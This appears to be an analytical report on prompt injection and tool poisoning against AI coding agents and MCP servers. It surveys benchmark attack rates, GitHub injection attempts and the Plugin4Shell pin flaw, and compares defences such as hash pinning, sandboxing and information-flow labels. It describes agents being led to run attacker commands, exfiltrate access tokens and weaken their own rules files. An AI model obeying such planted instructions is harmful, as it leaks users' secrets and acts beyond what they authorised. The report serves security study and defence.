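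A single low attack success rate does not establish that a model resists attacks. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's study but 70.9% of the time in MCPTox. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model could complete its tasks without an attack, so R1 may have resisted the attacks or may have had difficulty using the tools. Opus 4.8's many explicit refusals are better evidence that it detected the attacks.

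### Success rates for coding agents

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned rules files with a system called AIShellJack. They took rules files from a popular public collection and added an instruction to run certain commands "for debugging purposes", labelled as a mandatory first step. The 314 versions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran the attacker's commands in 41% to 84% of tests, depending on the setup.

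*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) measured commands that the agents "actually executed", which is stronger evidence than a request for a tool call. But the researchers had turned on the setting that lets an agent run commands without asking. Many developers use this setting, so the test is realistic for them, but the rates may not apply to someone who reviews each command. Some of the commands, such as listing a computer's environment variables, would do no harm unless the attacker took a further step.

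Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) found in *IssueTrojanBench* that 66.5% of attacks in bug reports got past every safeguard in Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. The models, rather than the software around them, made almost all of the rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the GPT models and blocked more of the high-impact actions.

Success rates varied widely by type of attack. According to Vaughan's article on the benchmark, *IssueTrojanBench*, instructions to install an attacker's package succeeded 96.6% of the time, and instructions to weaken the agent's own rules files 84.7%. Hidden scripts that would run again later succeeded 59.8% of the time, and attempts to overload the computer 24.9%. Agents probably installed the packages so often because this is a normal part of fixing software, as is running diagnostic commands like those in Tenet's agentjacking tests. The benchmark's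 696 variants all derive from six issues in two projects, so its precise percentages may not carry over to other code.

The developer's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests with malicious instructions in a project's own files. When the user asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time. When the user asked it to prepare the project's environment, and the instructions were in a configuration file, the rate was 31.0%. With the same model in OpenCode, another coding agent, the rates were 11.8% and 17.1%. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference, though the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested mostly did not.

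### Attempts on GitHub

All of these rates come from attacks that researchers staged. To find out what people attempt outside research, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that agents receive but the website does not display. They used language models to narrow the results, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

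Researchers found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items, and another four in the README files of two million popular projects. Most hidden text written for AI systems was harmless, and much of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 were in projects belonging to large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets.

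One of them, from July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. A hidden comment contained instructions for the agent that the project uses to find duplicate reports. That agent was supposed to encode the project's GitHub access token and store it under an innocent-looking name, so that a later step might publish it. The encoding would also have prevented GitHub from automatically masking the token in logs.

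Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five recent models, using imitation tools that did nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed 8 (19%), and the other four models followed none. Small models are a natural choice for an agent that must read every new issue, so the most vulnerable model in the test may be close to what many projects use. But each model gave only one response to each attack, so attacks that needed several steps could not finish.

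The census counted attempts and did not establish whether any worked. Some may have been security research, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an exploit ran. The search would also have missed attacks in plain view, like Invariant's issue, and any in a rules file. One in 3.3 million is therefore a minimum for GitHub as a whole.

### Malicious packages and files on real machines

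The best-known malicious MCP server used ordinary code rather than prompt injection. In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through Postmark, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Earlier versions were harmless, but an update added one line with the hidden recipient. Koi estimated from download numbers that about 300 organisations were using the package, but this is not a count of confirmed victims.

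The attack didn't require deceiving a model, and a scan of the tool's description would have found nothing. But the case shows that people install MCP servers from strangers and keep using them after an update, and a rug pull depends on both.

The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's machine in 2026 is closer to prompt injection, and it is evidence of an attack outside the laboratory. But the file alone does not prove that an agent obeyed it or that the customer lost anything. Establishing either would require a record of what the agent did. Microsoft said that similar techniques had been used against companies' agents in 2026, but it named no victim, so the same questions remain open.

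Another experiment reached real companies without harming them. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, with instructions for AI systems on how to use the site. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 such files and found 120 that pointed to software packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except report back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved in the installations. The websites' owners had not intended an attack, but a criminal could have registered the same names first.

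## What protects an agent, and who has taken responsibility?

Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the best models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but many agents run on weaker models, and a single successful attack can give an attacker a company's credentials. Developers therefore need defences that work even when a model follows the attacker's instructions. In its first report on tool poisoning, Invariant Labs proposed that applications show users the full tool descriptions, pin approved tools so that they cannot change unnoticed, and control how data moves between servers.

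### Showing the description and pinning it

Invariant Labs suggests using colours or separate panels to mark the text that goes to the model. This defence works against crude attacks if users read carefully, since anyone who read the addition tool's full description would have seen an instruction to open an SSH key. It works less well when the malicious text looks like a business rule, as in Microsoft's invoice scenario, or when someone connects ten servers with dozens of tools. It also fails against invisible characters unless the application displays them.

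Pinning deals with changes to a tool's definition after approval. The client computes a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does.

Suppose a user approves a tool whose description is "Returns a random fact". The client stores a hash of the tool's definition with the approval. The next day, the server sends a description that also contains instructions to forward WhatsApp messages. The client hashes the new definition and finds that it doesn't match the stored hash, so it withholds the new text from the model and shows the user both versions.

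The client has to check the hash of a tool's description before it adds the description to the context. Invariant recommends verifying the description before executing the tool, but that is too late to stop shadowing, which works even if the poisoned tool never runs. The hash should also cover the parameter descriptions, or an attacker could put the instructions there.

Pinning does not protect against a description that was malicious when the user approved it, or against instructions in a bug report that a legitimate tool fetches. A hash of the description would also have missed the postmark-mcp update, which changed only the code. Pinning the package's version would have kept users on the harmless release until they chose to upgrade. Legitimate developers also update their tools, so users will see many alerts about harmless changes and may start approving changes without reading them.

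### Plugin4Shell: a pin that agents did not check

Coding agents already used pins for plugins, which are add-ons that developers install from marketplaces. A marketplace reviews a version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of the code. The agent is supposed to install exactly that version.

In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a named line of development) whose name looked like the approved hash. Git, the software that fetches the code, could then deliver the attacker's branch. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. If automatic updates were on, the malicious code ran without the user clicking anything.

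The attacker first needs control of the repository, but this is realistic. AIR Security had earlier reported that 925 agent add-ons were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

The Plugin4Shell attack uses ordinary code and requires no prompt injection. It matters for tool descriptions because a pin protects users only if the client computes the hash of what it received and compares it with the approved one. The client can't rely on a version number or hash supplied by the server. Marketplaces could block some forms of the attack by restricting where plugins are hosted, but only the agents' developers could fully fix it. AIR Security sells a competing marketplace, which it says was unaffected.

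*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex had fixes by 21 September. GitHub Copilot had none by then, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

### Signed definitions and scanners

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, adds digital signatures to tool definitions. A provider signs each version with a private key and the client checks the signature with the matching public key, so an impostor without the private key cannot pass off a fake tool as a known company's. If the provider changes a definition, it has to issue a new version, and the user has to approve the tool again.

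A signature identifies the author but does not show that the text is safe. In Microsoft's scenario, the approved server's own developer could have signed the malicious update. The request for new approval would then be the only protection, as with a pin.

Scanners can help at the first approval, when there is no earlier version to compare. Invariant's MCP-scan checks tool descriptions for malicious instructions and for changes. It can also run as a proxy between the agent and its servers, checking calls as they happen. Scanners are weaker against wording they do not recognise. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner missed more than half of their scenarios, and Invariant's two reports give no detection rate for MCP-scan.

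Invariant was selling security tools when it recommended scanning and monitoring. The security company Snyk bought it in June 2025. Pillar Security, which described the rules file backdoor attack, also sells AI security products and offers a free scanner for rules files. In November 2026, Pillar announced that Vanta, a compliance software company, would buy it. Both firms published their attacks in enough detail for others to assess, but their claims about what their products prevent need independent tests.

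### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that software can use. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) points out that a server that adds numbers needs neither file access nor a network connection, so whoever deploys it can deny it both.

Sandboxing a local server stops malicious code in it from reading an SSH key. But in Invariant's attack, the agent read the key and sent it to the server. A remote server also runs outside the user's sandbox. The user therefore needs to sandbox the agent as well. An agent that can open only the current project's folder cannot read the key, whatever instructions a tool description contains. It could still send an email to the wrong person if it has an email tool.

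Limited permissions work in a similar way. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, advises developers to give a server's token access only to what its tools need, and to separate read access from write access. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which would have prevented the public pull request in Invariant's exploit. This mode would also prevent an agent from submitting a fix for a bug it had just read about. Only about 17% of users had turned it on by March 2026.

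### One repository per session

Data-flow rules let an agent have broad permissions but restrict how it combines them. In response to its own GitHub exploit, Invariant Labs published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The software raises a violation if two tool calls that act on repositories name different repositories or owners.

In the exploit, the agent's first call fetches the issues from the public Pacman repository, including the attacker's text. The agent tries to follow that text by requesting a file from a private repository. The software blocks this call because the repository name doesn't match the one in the first call. The owner's salary and plans to move never reach the model, so the agent can't publish them. The rule works without judging whether the issue is malicious.

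In Ntousakis's reconstruction, the agent first calls a tool that lists all the user's repositories. The published comparison may not catch this earlier call, because the call does not name a particular repository. The agent could then reveal the names of private projects, such as Jupiter Star, in a pull request on the Pacman repository.

The rule also blocks much legitimate work. The agent could not copy a fix from a private project into a public one, update a library and then the program that uses it, or check whether another project has already reported the same bug. Starting a new session for each repository avoids the problem, but the agent loses what it learned in the previous session. If the user copies the information across by hand, the system enforcing the rule can no longer track it.

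### Labelling tools by confidentiality

Ntousakis proposes a less restrictive design called SAMOS. It uses information flow control, which tracks how confidential data is and where it may go. All calls pass through a gateway between the client and its servers. Each tool has one label for what it reads and another for where it writes, and each label is either high or low. The session starts low unless the user chooses otherwise, and its level then changes with the data it handles.

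When the agent reads issues from the public repository, the session is labeled low. The malicious issue then leads the agent to request a private file, which is labeled high, so the gateway blocks the request. The table shows how both rules apply to the exploit and four other tasks, assuming the SAMOS labels are correct.

| Task | One repository per session | SAMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public issue, then a private file | Blocks | Blocks |
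| Fix the same bug in two public repositories | Blocks | Allows |
| Compare two private repositories | Blocks | Allows |
| Copy a private fix into a public repository | Blocks | Blocks |
| Make a harmful change to the Pacman game at an attacker's request | Allows | Allows |

SAMOS permits more ordinary work because its rule depends on confidentiality, not the repository's name. Neither rule prevents the harmful change to the game, because that attack involves only one repository and no private data.

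The labels are hard to get right. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests having the tool return a label with each file, or splitting it into separate tools for public and private files. Someone also has to label every tool by hand, and two levels cannot distinguish a salary from an unfinished README. SAMOS assumes the tools are trustworthy, so it is better suited to attacks like the GitHub exploit than to a malicious server that could supply false labels. Ntousakis worked through only the GitHub exploit and did not measure how often SAMOS would interrupt legitimate tasks.

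### How Cursor and GitHub responded

Pillar Security reported the rules file backdoor to Cursor on 26 February 2025. According to Karliner, Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, but Cursor maintained that its product had no vulnerability. Pillar reported the backdoor to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

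Developers can reasonably be expected to review code before using it, but they could not review instructions that GitHub's page did not display. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. This addresses Pillar's trick for people who review the file there, but it does not help with malicious instructions in plain view, or with a rules file that a library writes on the developer's machine, as in NVIDIA's demonstration.

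In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to its remote MCP server. By default, it blocks calls that contain an exposed secret, but most users get a link to override the block if they meant to publish the text. The scanning would not have stopped Invariant's exploit, because prose about a person's salary has no recognisable format, as an access token does.

### What MCP requires of clients

MCP lets servers attach annotations to their tools, including whether a tool only reads data, can destroy anything, or deals with outside systems. A client can use these to decide when to ask for confirmation. In a March 2026 post, MCP's maintainers explained that the annotations are only hints, because a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files.

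If an application skips confirmation for read-only tools, a tool falsely annotated as read-only could run without confirmation. Clients are therefore supposed to rely on annotations only from trusted servers, but most clients trust any server that has been installed. The maintainers also noted that annotations do not help the model resist prompt injection, and that an email search tool may be safe or dangerous depending on which other tools the agent has. They recommend sandboxing or network controls for anyone who must guarantee that data cannot leave.

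Annotations could still support rules on data flow. At the time of the post, developers had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. A client could use labels like these to detect when a session has read untrusted text and then require approval before the agent sends anything out.

The Model Context Protocol specification released on 28 July 2026 requires little of clients. Its page on tools says that clients "must" treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted, but most of its advice on consent uses the weaker "should". Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation, and let a person refuse a call. The page does not require them to show a tool's full description, pin it, or ask again after it changes. A client could therefore meet every requirement on the page and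 still pass the model a description that was maliciously changed after approval.

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new requirement on tool descriptions or consent. Servers must now state how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh (five minutes in the specification's example). This reduces unnecessary requests but does not pin the descriptions, so the client may fetch a different one when the time is up. Another change forbids servers from varying their list between connections, but a malicious server can ignore that rule.

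The release strengthened authorization, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server. If a response names the login service that issued it, clients must now check that name, and they must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. These measures help prevent a client from sending credentials to the wrong place, but they do not address tool poisoning, in which a client can connect to the intended server with valid credentials and still receive malicious text.

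### Guidance from OWASP and the NSA

Tool poisoning is the third category in the MCP top ten from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP's definition is broader than Invariant's because it covers compromised tools, plugins and their outputs, as well as misleading or biased information. A defence that checks only descriptions would therefore miss some of these attacks. The list is still in beta and has separate categories for prompt injection and software supply chain attacks.

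The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further consent. It recommends choosing maintained projects, giving MCP servers the strictest available code review, and running them locally where possible. Reviewers need to read the tool descriptions as well as the code.

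The NSA blames the GitHub exploit on the lack of narrow permissions and describes "malicious or compromised tools" reading private repositories. Invariant's demonstration used GitHub's legitimate tools, so looking for compromised ones would not have found the cause.

### Who should be responsible?

The argument for making users responsible is that they choose the servers, issue the access tokens and approve the calls. Microsoft and deepset used a version of this argument when they rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports. A company with a security team can reasonably take on some of this responsibility. An individual can refuse to install an unknown server, but cannot judge a change that the application does not show.

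Server developers can offer narrow permissions, separate public data from private data, and scan for secrets. These measures help only when the developer is honest, and even an honest developer has no control over the agent's other tools.

The client can best catch a rug pull because it receives every description before the model does. It can store the approved version and compare later ones against it. Plugin4Shell also needed a fix in the agents themselves. Preventing leaks between honest tools is harder for a client, because it requires knowing which data is private and which transfers the user wants. A company that deploys an agent often has that information and can set the rules.

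The maintainers of MCP's software kit also think applications should guard against rug pulls, but the specification does not require it. The NSA quotes MCP's documentation as saying that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". That is true, but the specification already contains many requirements that depend on developers' cooperation. It could also require clients to compare each tool definition with the approved version and ask for approval again if it has changed. Buyers could then test for that behaviour, and a client that skipped the check would be breaking the standard.
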